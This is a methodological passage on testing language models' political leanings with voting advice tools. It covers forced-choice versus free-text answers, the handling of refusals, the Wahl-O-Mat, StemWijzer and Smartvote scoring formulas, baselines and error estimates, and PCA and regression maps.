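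Among the changed answers that count on the Compass's economic axis, 66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral moved from left to right. On the social axis, 84.6% and 69.2% moved from authoritarian to libertarian. Yes-saying, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is a simpler explanation than a change of ideology. If multiple choice encourages yes-saying, it will produce agreement with some left-wing economic propositions and some authoritarian social ones, and free-text answers will then look more right-wing and more libertarian. The free-text prompts may also have encouraged disagreement. Yes-saying can't explain why models land on the left of the Compass, though. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 propositions where agreement is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would come out on the right.

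The free-text experiment removed the list of answers, but its prompts still told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. It also covered only two models, both now old and chosen because they were unusually willing to answer.

### Free text from newer models

Later researchers have repeated parts of this test on models from 2025 and 2026. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models answered both on a five-point scale and in free text of up to 50 words. Three of the ten models then scored the texts on the same scale, without labels showing which model had written each one, and the study used the median score. For the seven models with downloadable weights, the two formats put a model on the same side of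 the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. The correlation between the formats was 0.58, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

The format probably doesn't explain all of the remaining disagreement. The questions in this comparison contained loaded terms or assumptions, because the study was about how models react to them, and some of the paired tasks asked for different things. In multiple choice, for instance, a model agreed or disagreed that immigration depresses wages, while in free text it had to explain how immigration does so. The judges also made errors. Any two of them agreed on whether the open models' texts were for, neutral or against only 70% to 78% of the time.

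The judges' agreement fell to between 40% and 58% for the three closed models, Claude, GPT and Gemini. Three people also rated 200 of the texts, and their median rating was on the same side as the judges' in 80.5% of cases. All 200 texts came from open models, so nobody had checked the coding of free text against human readers for the closed models, where it was least certain.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, used essays to measure a model's default political position and the range of positions it will express. They had 27 models write a short essay on each Compass proposition, first with no role and then in eight extreme political roles, such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated more than 17,000 essays on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. When reduced to agree or disagree, its ratings matched the two researchers' on 90.3% of a sample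 of 248 essays. The positions a model reached in the eight roles mark out an area on the map, which they call its Overton window, after the term for the range of views a society finds acceptable. This area covered 67.5% of the map for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1.

Without a role, 15 of the 27 models came out on the economic left and the other 12 near the centre. The left lean therefore does not depend on giving the models a list of answers, but without a multiple-choice test of the same models we can't tell whether the essays made it weaker or stronger. Individual positions need some caution because Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have exactly the same coordinates in the results, which looks like an error.

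*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports the free-text test closest to a voting advice tool. It combined each of 107 statements, 97 from three Swedish VAAs and ten new ones, with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, policy briefs and letters. Six models completed these tasks in the weeks before the September 2026 election, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five degrees of support or opposition, plus refusals. Most of ChatGPT's texts were neutral or balanced on 77 of the statements. Most of Grok's were neutral on only nine, and on 50 most of its texts gave only arguments in favour. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

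Averaging partly explains these small gaps, since a model that writes balanced texts ends up near the middle of the scale, while every party has a clear position for or against. Bruinsma and colleagues call one set of prompts neutral, but their example requests an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is only one side of the issue. This may be one reason no model mostly opposed any of the 107 statements. When the prompt described the proposal as a bad idea, all six models argued against it at least 97% of the time. Human checks of the classifier were incomplete when the study came out.

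Research on survey questions more generally has not settled in which direction forced choice shifts answers. *GYROval* (2026) reviews one study in which cultural leanings grew stronger when the list of answer options was removed, and another in which multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent.

### What to do with a refusal

A reply without a usable answer is not always a refusal. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sorts replies into valid answers, refusals, hedges, deflections, malformed replies, errors and texts cut off by a length limit. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank texts, nearly all because it had used up its token allowance, so counting them as political caution would have been a mistake. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating on only 59 of 122 survey questions. On the rest,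 it mostly wrote general overviews of the issue without giving a rating, and it did the same in a trial with ten times as many tokens.

Refusals also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to choose between two positions on disputed American issues. Claude models, especially Opus 4, refused 37.8% of the time on legal abortion, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 83.3% on gun control. Refusal rates dropped sharply when the prompt also contained arguments, even an equal number for each side. Smartvote, unlike Wahl-O-Mat, provides arguments for and against with its questions, so a model's refusal rates on the two tools may differ for reasons unrelated to German or Swiss politics.

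The simplest way to deal with a refusal is to drop it and score the remaining answers. This works if refusals are spread evenly over the subjects, but they usually aren't. When invented users first described themselves in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the questions about abortion and 2.5% of those about Ukraine. An average of the answered questions would therefore reflect its answers on Ukraine much more than those on abortion. Refusals also varied by user, with Llama 4 Scout refusing 13.5% of questions from self-described conservatives and 3.1% from self-described liberals.

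When a model refuses a question, dropping that question for every model keeps the comparison equal. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to a European survey, left out any question that at least one model had refused entirely. This rule removed one of the most directly political questions in the survey, which asked respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale. 14.9% of the human respondents had also declined to answer it.

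Researchers can also exclude models that refuse too often. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* left out four of 72 models because they refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 83.6%, and its refusals on Swiss ballot proposals varied with the language and the amount of detail. The finding that the remaining models lie close together therefore applies only to models that answered most of the questions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) warns of the same selection effect in its results on American politicians, where Claude 3 Haiku gave figures for Donald Trump but not for Kamala Harris.

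Coding a refusal as neutral keeps both the model and the question in the analysis, but it pulls the result towards the middle. On Smartvote, it also creates an answer that no user can choose. *Progressive in Principle* coded scattered missing answers this way, then tried other values in place of the midpoint. The models stayed to the left of the parliament's centre each time, which makes the neutral coding much easier to accept.

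The last option is to resubmit refused questions, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did up to five times for the questions from their invented users. This fills in most of the missing answers but gives rare answers too much weight, because a model that refuses five times and answers "agree" on the sixth attempt is coded the same as one that answers "agree" immediately. For Claude Haiku 5.5, they compared several ways of treating refusals, using the gap between its answers to liberal and conservative users on the five-point scale.

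| Treatment of missing answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Use every answer, including those from repeated attempts | 0.615 |
| Keep only questions answered for both the liberal and the conservative version of a user | 0.579 |
| Code the remaining non-answers as neutral | 0.551 |
| Use only the answers from repeated attempts | 0.472 |
| Give the missing answers the most extreme possible values | −0.045 to 1.146 |

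The first four results are fairly similar, so refusals are unlikely to have caused the gap. The last row shows that the data alone cannot rule this out, because about 12% of the answers were still missing after six attempts.

The same kind of check works for party rankings. Suppose a model answers 34 of 38 statements, matching the Greens on 24 and the SPD on 22, and the two parties disagree on all four statements it refused. If the missing answers all matched the Greens, the Greens would lead 28 to 22. If they all matched the SPD, the SPD would lead 26 to 24, so the four refusals leave it unclear which party is nearest.

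### When forced choice makes sense

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answers as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, but concedes that they lose much of what an open answer would contain. A fixed list needs no judge, so it avoids the coding errors that occur with free text. It also gives the model the same task as the voters and parties who fill in Wahl-O-Mat. The forced answers fall on the same side as free text in seven cases out of ten, so they are not arbitrary.

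The drawback of forced choice is that it can produce a stance hardly any user would see. When a user asks ChatGPT for a speech on a Swedish policy, it usually writes a balanced text, whatever it would answer if forced to say yes or no. Some users do demand a one-word answer, and the forced result is realistic for them, but a test that uses only forced choice doesn't measure how common such demands are. Forced choice is a reasonable way to compare the leanings of models, but researchers need tasks like the Swedish ones to find out what voters read. Ideally, they would run both kinds of test on the same statements.

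Röttger and colleagues found that eight of the 12 Compass studies did not report their generation settings, such as the temperature, which makes the results hard to check. A tester should publish at least:

- the full system prompt and question, in the original language, with the permitted answers and any arguments supplied;
- the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the token limit and whether reasoning was on;
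- the number of runs per statement, whether they shared a conversation, and how the runs became one answer;
- the share of valid answers without any forcing, next to the share with it;
- neutral answers, hedges, refusals and technical failures, counted separately for each model and statement;
- the rule for missing answers, and whether the nearest party changes under another rule;
- for free text, the classifier's instructions and a human check that includes texts from every model tested.

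Röttger and colleagues also recommend using tests that resemble real use and limiting claims to the setting of the test. For example, a study could report that the model matched the Greens on 28 of 38 statements when told to answer yes, neutral or no, but calling the model a Green voter would go beyond that setting.

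## Turning answers into agreement scores

Once every statement has an answer, a formula turns the answers into one percentage per party. The arithmetic can be done by hand, but the percentages are easy to misread because a respondent with no views can score more than 60% with some parties. The ChatGPT study by Hartmann and colleagues is a good example to work through because its appendix lists all the answers from the main run next to those of the parties. The researchers posted it on 5 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release.

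### The same questionnaire six times

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte registered their plans before collecting data. They gave ChatGPT the 38 statements of the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat in the order users see them. Judging by the example they published, each prompt began "You can only answer with", listed the permitted answers and ended with the statement. For Wahl-O-Mat, the permitted answers were "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". ChatGPT tended to add reasons anyway, and its replies to the German statements averaged 85 words. It agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with five and was neutral on 13. The researchers then entered these answers on the Wahl-O-Mat website, which showed 72.4% agreement with the Greens, 67.1% with the Left and 38.2% with the AfD.

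The appendix gives the statements in English, translated with DeepL, and some of the translations are wrong. One German statement proposed ending coal power earlier than the planned date of 2038, but in the English version the exit "is to be preferred". Another proposed that Germany leave the European Union, but the translation reads "Germany is said to leave". If ChatGPT received these versions, it answered slightly different questions than the parties did.

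The researchers then went through the questionnaire five more times. The first time they changed nothing, to see how consistent ChatGPT was. In the other four, they reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated each statement, or translated the prompts into Spanish. The total of 630 statements in the study's abstract includes these repetitions. Of these, 130 were different: 38 German, 30 Dutch and 62 from the Political Compass.

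| Run | Left | SPD | Greens | FDP | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 67.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| Exact repetition | 63.2% | 57.9% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| Order reversed | 71.1% | 60.5% | 71.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| Polite wording | 73.7% | 65.8% | 78.9% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 31.6% |
| Negated statements | 75.0% | 64.5% | 75.0% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
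| Spanish | 71.1% | 65.8% | 71.1% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 39.5% |

The Greens come first or tie for first in all six runs, with scores from 65.8% to 78.9%, and the AfD always comes last. The Left ties with the Greens in three runs (the paper's text mentions only two of them) and is second in the rest. On average, the Greens lead the Left by only 2.2 points. *Artificial intelligence has an opinion* (2023), an article from Hartmann's university, TUM, ranks the SPD ahead of the Left, although the Left scored higher than the SPD in every run.

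Repeating the test with exactly the same wording lowered the Greens' score by 6.6 points, and no rewording changed it by more than that. Since each variation was run only once, the effect of wording cannot be separated from chance, and the higher score with polite wording is not evidence that politeness moves ChatGPT's answers closer to the Greens' positions.

### The Wahl-O-Mat formula

The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Rechenmodell* (2022) explains how Wahl-O-Mat calculates its percentages. A party gets two points on a statement if it gave the same answer as the user, one point if the answers are one step apart (such as "agree" and "neutral") and none if they are opposite. The site adds up the points and divides the total by the maximum possible. Statements the user marks as important count double, and skipped statements are left out. In the agency's example, a user skips two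 of the 38 statements and marks seven others as important, so the maximum is 86 points. A party with 54 points scores 62.8%.

Without weights, the rule is easier to write down if "agree" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "disagree" as 0. The distance between two answers is the difference between their numbers, and the score is

agreement score = 100 × (1 − total distance / number of statements).

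In the main run, ChatGPT gave the same answer as the Greens on 21 statements, was one step away on 13 and took the opposite side on four. The total distance is 13 × 0.5 + 4 = 10.5. Dividing this by the 38 statements gives 0.276, so the score is 72.4%. ChatGPT gave the same answer as the AfD on eight statements, was one step away on 13 and took the opposite side on 17, for a distance of 23.5 and a score of 38.2%. The same calculation, applied to the answers in the study's appendix, gives its other four scores.

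On the four statements where ChatGPT disagreed with the Greens, its answers were not those of a typical Green voter. It rejected a motorway speed limit and agreed with three proposals that the Greens had turned down: abolishing the solidarity surcharge (a supplement to income tax), granting asylum only to people who face political persecution, and letting companies decide whether staff may work from home.

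ChatGPT's 72.4% agreement with the Greens can be compared with the parties' scores with each other. By the same formula, the Greens' own answers score 86.8% with the Left, 71.1% with the SPD and 15.8% with the AfD. ChatGPT was therefore about as close to the Greens as the SPD was, and much further from them than the Left was.

The 13 neutral answers pull all of ChatGPT's scores towards 50%, because nearly every one is half a point from the party's answer. Wahl-O-Mat would also have let the researchers skip these statements. On the remaining 25, ChatGPT scores 82% with the Greens and 30% with the AfD, and the gap between the two parties grows from 34 to 52 percentage points. Skipping the statements gives better scores if "neutral" stands for no answer, but not if it stands for a compromise.

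### What a respondent without opinions would score

A respondent who ignores what the statements propose would still score above zero with every party, so a score of 72.4% should not be judged against zero. The table compares ChatGPT's scores with those of three such respondents. The first agrees with every statement, and the second is always neutral. The third gives ChatGPT's mix of 20 "agree", 13 "neutral" and five "disagree", but in random order. The study does not include these baselines, which come from applying the Wahl-O-Mat formula to the party answers in its appendix.

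| Party | ChatGPT, main run | Always "agree" | Always "neutral" | ChatGPT's mix in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 67.1% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| SPD | 64.5% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Greens | 72.4% | 63.2% | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| FDP | 55.3% | 56.6% | 61.8% | 56.6% |
| CDU/CSU | 55.3% | 48.7% | 61.8% | 53.5% |
| AfD | 38.2% | 50.0% | 52.6% | 50.9% |

Agreeing with every statement favours the SPD and the Greens because they agreed with more of the 38 statements than the other parties did (25 and 23, respectively). Always answering "neutral" favours the FDP and the CDU/CSU, which each chose it nine times, while the SPD never did. Ceron and colleagues have likewise compared language models with a simulated respondent that always agrees.

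The last column takes one more step. When the Greens agreed with a statement, a random draw from ChatGPT's answers earns (20 × 1 + 13 × 0.5) / 38 = 0.697 on average. When they disagreed, it earns (5 × 1 + 13 × 0.5) / 38 = 0.303, and when they were neutral, 0.671. The Greens agreed 23 times, disagreed 13 times and were neutral twice, so the expected score is

100 × (23 × 0.697 + 13 × 0.303 + 2 × 0.671) / 38 = 56.1%.

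ChatGPT's real score with the Greens is 22 points above 50%. Its mix of answers alone accounts for about six of those points, so yes-saying explains part of the high score, but most of the 22 points depend on which statements ChatGPT agreed with. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because the score is 16 points above the average for random orderings, and scores from those orderings typically differ from that average by about 5.5 points.

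The SPD's score of 64.5% looks weaker against these baselines. It is about eight points above the random-order baseline and slightly below what a respondent who agrees with everything would get. The Left's result looks stronger, because it scored 15 points above its baseline. That is almost the same margin as the Greens', although its raw score was five points lower than theirs. The FDP and CDU/CSU scores are both within two points of their random-order baselines, so they are no evidence that ChatGPT is close to or far from those parties.

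The AfD's low score is in some ways better evidence of a lean than the Greens' high one. The AfD agreed with 18 statements and disagreed with 18, so a respondent who ignores the content will score about 50% with it, whether they mostly agree, mostly disagree or stay neutral. ChatGPT scored 38.2% with the AfD, and below 45% in all six runs.

The run with negated statements tests yes-saying more directly. A respondent who agrees with everything will also agree with "Air traffic should not be taxed higher", which amounts to rejecting the tax. If the researchers reversed such answers before scoring them, this respondent would score only 36.8% with the Greens. ChatGPT scored 75.0%, so in that case it must have changed most of its answers when the statements were negated. If they did not reverse the answers, a score of 75% would mean that ChatGPT gave much the same answers to opposite proposals.

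### Uncertainty from the choice of statements

Hartmann and colleagues calculated error bars for the party scores from the differences between the six runs. For the Greens, this standard error is about 1.8 points. It measures how precisely the six runs estimate the average score on these 38 statements, but not how much the score would change with other statements.

The 38 statements can be treated as a sample of the issues that the editors might have chosen. On each one, ChatGPT earned 1, 0.5 or 0 with the Greens, and these values have a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard error of the average is

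0.34 / √38 = 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. A different set of 38 statements could therefore easily have produced a score of 67% or 78%, and about one set in twenty would fall outside the range from 61% to 83%. This is a rough guide, since editors do not pick statements at random. Running the same questionnaire a hundred times would not reduce this uncertainty. It takes more statements.

Comparing two parties needs its own calculation, because both are scored against the same ChatGPT answers and the parties often agree with each other. The Greens and the Left are equally far from ChatGPT on 33 of the 38 statements, so their gap of 5.3 points depends on the other five. ChatGPT was closer to the Greens on the church tax, tax benefits for married couples without children, the carbon price and the constitutional limit on government debt. It was closer to the Left on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline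 from Russia. The standard error of the gap is 3.7 points.

The statement on the church tax, which the state collects for religious communities, accounts for half of the gap between the Greens and the Left. ChatGPT and the Greens agreed that the state should continue to collect it, while the Left disagreed. If ChatGPT had answered "disagree", both parties would have scored 69.7%. Its answer put the Greens clearly ahead, though few people would call support for the church tax a sign of green ideology. If the gap per statement stayed the same, it would take roughly 75 statements for the lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for calling a difference significant.

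The gap between the Greens and the AfD is 34.2 points, about three times its standard error of 11.2. The main run therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT's answers were closer to the Greens than to the AfD, but not that they were closer to the Greens than to the Left.

The paper reports a significance test (p = 0.011) on the number of identical answers, which was 21 for the Greens, 19 for the Left, 18 for the SPD, 12 for the CDU/CSU, 11 for the FDP and eight for the AfD. A significant result means only that these six numbers differ by more than chance would suggest, so it does not establish the order of the parties. The test also treats the 6 × 38 comparisons as independent, although they all use the same 38 answers from ChatGPT. For instance, when ChatGPT agreed to a minimum wage of at least 12 euros, it matched the Left, the SPD and the Greens at once.

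### From scores to vote shares

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the German electorate. For this they converted each agreement score into a kind of vote share by dividing it by the sum of all six scores:

share of party i = score of party i / sum of the six scores.

The Greens' 72.4% becomes a share of 20.5%, and the Left's 67.1% becomes 19.0%. The researchers then subtracted the parties' results in the 2021 election, rescaled so that the six parties add up to 100%. The Left exceeded its election result by the most, 13.7 points, followed by the Greens with 4.3 and the FDP with 3.1. The researchers took this as further support for a pro-environmental and left-libertarian orientation.

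Most of these differences come from the conversion to shares. A respondent who scored the same with all six parties would give each a share of 16.7%. The Left won about 5.3% of the rescaled vote, so equal scores alone would put it 11.3 points above its election result, and ChatGPT's answers add only 2.4 points. The Greens won about 16.2%, so equal scores would put them only 0.4 points above their result, and ChatGPT's answers add the other 3.9.

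If all parties had equal scores, the difference for the FDP would be 4.1 points, more than the 3.1 in the paper. ChatGPT's answers therefore gave the FDP a smaller share than an indifferent respondent's would have. The positive difference does not indicate a liberal leaning, although the paper presents it as evidence of one.

The formula also pushes the vote shares closer together, because opposing parties still have a fair number of answers in common. If the Greens filled in the questionnaire exactly as they did for Wahl-O-Mat, the formula would give them a Green vote share of 28.4% and an AfD share of 4.5%. ChatGPT's AfD share is 10.8%, close to the party's real result, even though the AfD is by far the furthest from its answers. A voter picks one party, usually one near the top of the list, and an agreement score doesn't measure how likely a voter is to pick the fifth or sixth, so it is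 better not to convert the scores into vote shares.

### Dutch answers and the StemWijzer rule

The Dutch part of the study used the 30 statements from StemWijzer's 2021 edition. ChatGPT's highest score was 47%, with the green party GroenLinks, followed by 40% with both the Socialist Party and the social democratic PvdA. For example, ChatGPT agreed that new housing developments should include at least 40% social housing and rejected a new nuclear power plant.

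ChatGPT's higher score with the German Greens, at 72%, than with the Dutch GroenLinks doesn't show that it was much closer to the German party, because the Dutch tool, StemWijzer, has a stricter formula. According to ProDemos' *De StemWijzer, stap voor stap*, the result is the number of statements on which the user and the party agree. Answering "neither" adds nothing to the score with a party that chose "agree" or "disagree". In the study's appendix, ChatGPT and GroenLinks have identical answers on 14 of 30 statements, or 46.7%.

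Wahl-O-Mat's formula would give half a point for each of the ten statements on which ChatGPT and GroenLinks were one step apart, raising GroenLinks' score to 63.3%. StemWijzer's formula would lower the German Greens' score from 72.4% to 55.3%. The gap between the two parties' scores is 25 points in the published figures, but about nine points if either formula is applied to both.

ChatGPT answered "neither" to 11 of the 30 Dutch statements, and GroenLinks did so only once. At least ten statements therefore could not match, so ChatGPT's highest possible score with GroenLinks was 67%. Parties have learned to avoid "neither", which is partly why a chatbot that hedges gets low scores from StemWijzer. CDA's *Handreiking deelname stemwijzers* (2021), a guide for local branches of the Dutch Christian Democrats, advises them to choose "agree" or "disagree" almost always, even when their view is more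 nuanced, and to put the nuance in the written explanation. It notes that "neither" was the least popular answer among users on every one of the 30 statements in 2021.

The Dutch ranking is also less secure than the German one. The appendix shows 12 identical answers for the Socialist Party and 11 for the PvdA, which gives the PvdA 36.7% rather than the 40% in the text. A right-wing populist party has ten, one fewer than the PvdA. Some of these matches come from ChatGPT answers that are unusual for the left, such as rejecting free child care and the legal sale of soft drugs, and supporting fewer community service sentences. GroenLinks leads this party by 13 points, with a standard error of about 12. With half points for neighbouring answers, the populist party is five points behind the PvdA and level with the social liberals, so its high position is partly due to StemWijzer's scoring rule.

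A tendency to agree with statements cannot have raised the Dutch left-wing parties' scores much, because ChatGPT disagreed with 11 of the 30 statements and agreed with only eight. The Dutch test was run only once, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed in a second run.

### Squared distances and other rules

Smartvote used a third kind of formula until 2025. It codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and it used to combine the differences as a straight-line (Euclidean) distance, as smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2019) sets out. Without weights, and with answers again coded from 0 to 1, the score was

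agreement score = 100 × (1 − √(sum of squared differences / number of questions)).

Squaring makes large disagreements count for more. Four half-point differences weigh as much as one full disagreement, compared with two in Wahl-O-Mat. The square root then lowers most scores. Two people who give opposite answers to a quarter of the questions and identical answers to the rest would score 75% on Wahl-O-Mat and 50% with this formula. The old rule also squared the user's weights, so a question with double weight counted four times as much inside the root. The 2019 document included a warning that a 70% score did not mean identical answers to 70% of the questions.

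Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) describes the current rule, which adds up the plain differences, as Wahl-O-Mat does. In its example, a voter answers "yes" to four questions and a candidate answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". The differences of 100, 75, 25 and 0 add up to half the maximum, so the score is 50%. The old formula would have given the same pair 36%, and StemWijzer's rule would give 25%. A researcher who tested a model with Smartvote's own scores in 2025 and again in 2026 could therefore find it closer to every party even if its answers had not changed.

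The table applies the three formulas to the same 38 answers that ChatGPT gave in the main German run.

| Party | Wahl-O-Mat | StemWijzer | Smartvote until 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 67.1% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| SPD | 64.5% | 47.4% | 48.1% |
| Greens | 72.4% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| FDP | 55.3% | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| CDU/CSU | 55.3% | 31.6% | 42.6% |
| AfD | 38.2% | 21.1% | 27.0% |

The Greens, the Left and the SPD stay in the same order under every rule, and the AfD remains last. The FDP and the CDU/CSU tie under Wahl-O-Mat's rule, but StemWijzer's rule puts the CDU/CSU ahead and Smartvote's old rule puts the FDP ahead, because the FDP had fewer identical answers but also fewer opposite ones. The FDP's score ranges from 29% to 55% across the rules, a wider range than the six runs produced for any party.

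Other tools score answers differently. EU&I uses five answers, from "completely disagree" at 0 to "completely agree" at 100, and averages the match over all statements, according to euandi's *Calculating the nearest political party*. VoteSwiper gives one point for each matching answer, or two if the user has given the question double weight, according to its *How is the result calculated?* If a party completely agrees with a statement and a model answers "tend to agree", the model loses a quarter of the available score on a five-point scale, while a tool that accepts only exact matches on the same scale would give it no points.

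The choice of formula affected the percentages for ChatGPT's German answers but not which party came first. But when Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recalculated the results of real StemWijzer users with other distance measures, they found that a majority would have received different advice.

In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used seven formulas to recalculate the top candidates for 485,838 Smartvote users from the 2023 Swiss election, then calculated each party's share of those top places. With the squared formula, The Centre, a moderate party, got 21.9% of the places and the Greens 12.3%. With plain differences the figures were 19.7% and 14.2%, and with exact matches 16.1% and 16.5%. The voters' and candidates' answers were the same each time, so the change of formula alone moved the Greens from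 well behind The Centre to slightly ahead.

The squared formula helps moderate candidates because one who answers "rather yes" instead of "yes" can never be at the maximum distance from a voter. Berdoz and colleagues found that a party whose candidates all softened their answers would triple its places on average under the old Smartvote rule, while plain differences would limit the gain to 46%. They recommended plain differences as one replacement, and Smartvote's operators were already considering them.

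They also found that many users scored below 70% even with their best-matching candidate, and that the typical top score differed from party to party. A model that scores 65% on Smartvote may therefore be as close to its nearest candidate as an ordinary voter is, while on Wahl-O-Mat a respondent who agrees with every statement scores about 65% with the SPD. To compare models across countries or years, researchers need to score all the individual answers with one formula, which is possible only if the testers have published those answers.

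## From agreement scores to a position on a map

An agreement score compares a model with one party at a time, while a map shows the model and all the parties together, usually on two axes. To draw a map, a researcher has to reduce 38 answers, or several thousand votes, to two numbers for each party and model. Principal component analysis uses only the answers, while regression also uses experts' ratings of the parties.

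### How principal component analysis draws a map

The German test by Hartmann and colleagues produced a table with a row for each party and a column for each statement, with the answers coded from 0 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree". Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts each column's average. It then looks for a set of weights, one per statement, that spreads the rows as far apart as possible. A party's coordinate on the first axis is

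coordinate = w₁(a₁ − m₁) + w₂(a₂ − m₂) + … + w₃₈(a₃₈ − m₃₈),

where a is the party's answer to a statement, m is the average answer and w is the weight. The second axis repeats the search for whatever spread remains, at right angles to the first. Statements that divide the parties in the same way reinforce each other. A statement that everyone supports, such as more money for projects against antisemitism, has no effect.

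PCA uses no information about which parties are left-wing, so researchers name the axes after seeing the map. The direction of an axis is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every weight gives an equally good solution. On the published German map, agreeing with an earlier coal exit or with dual citizenship moves a party towards the right-hand side, so the left-wing parties appear there. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reverses its first axis so that left-wing parties appear on the left.

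### ChatGPT as one of seven rows

Hartmann and colleagues ran the PCA on the six German parties and ChatGPT together, so ChatGPT's answers helped determine the axes. On the resulting map, ChatGPT is between the Greens, the Left and the FDP, and opposite the AfD. The researchers took its closeness to the FDP as a sign of a left-libertarian position.

The alternative, which the paper does not use, is to fit the axes to the parties alone and then calculate ChatGPT's coordinates with the same weights. The table below gives the coordinates from both calculations, based on the answers in the paper's appendix, with the left-wing parties on the negative side.

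| | Parties only: axis 1 | Parties only: axis 2 | With ChatGPT: axis 1 | With ChatGPT: axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| Greens | −2.4 | 0.7 | −2.3 | 0.6 |
| SPD | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| FDP | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| CDU/CSU | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| AfD | 2.8 | −1.0 | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| ChatGPT | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The first axis is clearly left-right. The second has the FDP and the Greens at one end and the SPD and the AfD at the other. This is not a standard political dimension, and "libertarian" would be a poor label for it. The axis reflects statements such as the one proposing student grants that don't depend on parents' income, which the FDP and the Greens supported and the SPD and the AfD rejected.

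Including ChatGPT in the fit changes how close the parties appear to it. On the parties-only map, the Greens and the SPD are both about 1.7 units from ChatGPT, with the Greens slightly closer. On the joint map, the FDP is slightly closer than the SPD, at 2.2 units compared with 2.3. But ChatGPT agreed more with the SPD than with the FDP over all 38 statements, so its apparent closeness to the FDP partly results from how the researchers drew the map.

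Both maps also put ChatGPT nearer the centre than any party, which makes it look moderate. The parties-only map captures 77% of the variance among the six parties but only about 14% of the squared distance between ChatGPT and the average party, so most of what sets ChatGPT's answers apart is in directions the map leaves out. Even the 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because five axes are always enough to capture all the variance among six parties.

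### Fitting the map to 184 politicians

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* fitted its axes to the answers that 184 members of the Swiss National Council, the lower house of parliament, gave to 67 Smartvote questions, then projected the models onto those axes. It excluded eight other questions about dividing up a budget. Two components explained 66.8% of the variance, which is a stronger result than the German 77% because the answers could have varied along as many as 67 axes.

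The first axis put the six main parties in their usual left-right order, except for one pair of neighbours. All 66 models formed a tight cluster to the left of the average member. The average model was 131 units from that member, equivalent to moving each of the 67 answers by 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The models' agreement scores were generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens, but on the map the average model was closest to the Green Liberals and The Centre. A model can agree with the Social Democrats more often than with any other party and still disagree with them on many questions, and each disagreement moves it towards the middle of the map.

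The centre of the Swiss map is the average member of parliament, which gives larger parties more weight. The right-wing Swiss People's Party supplied 58 of the 184 members and the Green Liberals only ten. In the German PCA, each party counts once, whatever its size, so "left of centre" refers to a different centre in each study.

### Regression on expert ratings

PCA axes differ from country to country, so a model's German position is hard to compare with its Swiss one. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) instead used the left-right and GAL-TAN ratings from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Both scales run from 0 to 10, with low numbers for left and GAL.

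They collected real parliamentary votes in three countries:

| Country | Motions | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

They removed the title and preamble of each motion, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action. They prompted the model to vote for or against and to reply with only that word. In the Spanish test it could also abstain, as members of the Spanish parliament can.

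To convert votes into map positions, Chen and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS). Ordinary regression doesn't work with 15 parties and 2,701 motions, because countless sets of weights would perfectly reproduce the experts' ratings of the parties. PLS first combines the votes into a few weighted sums, chosen to covary as strongly as possible with those ratings, and predicts the ratings from the sums. The researchers fitted the weights to the parties only and applied them unchanged to the language models. Ridge regression gave very similar placements.

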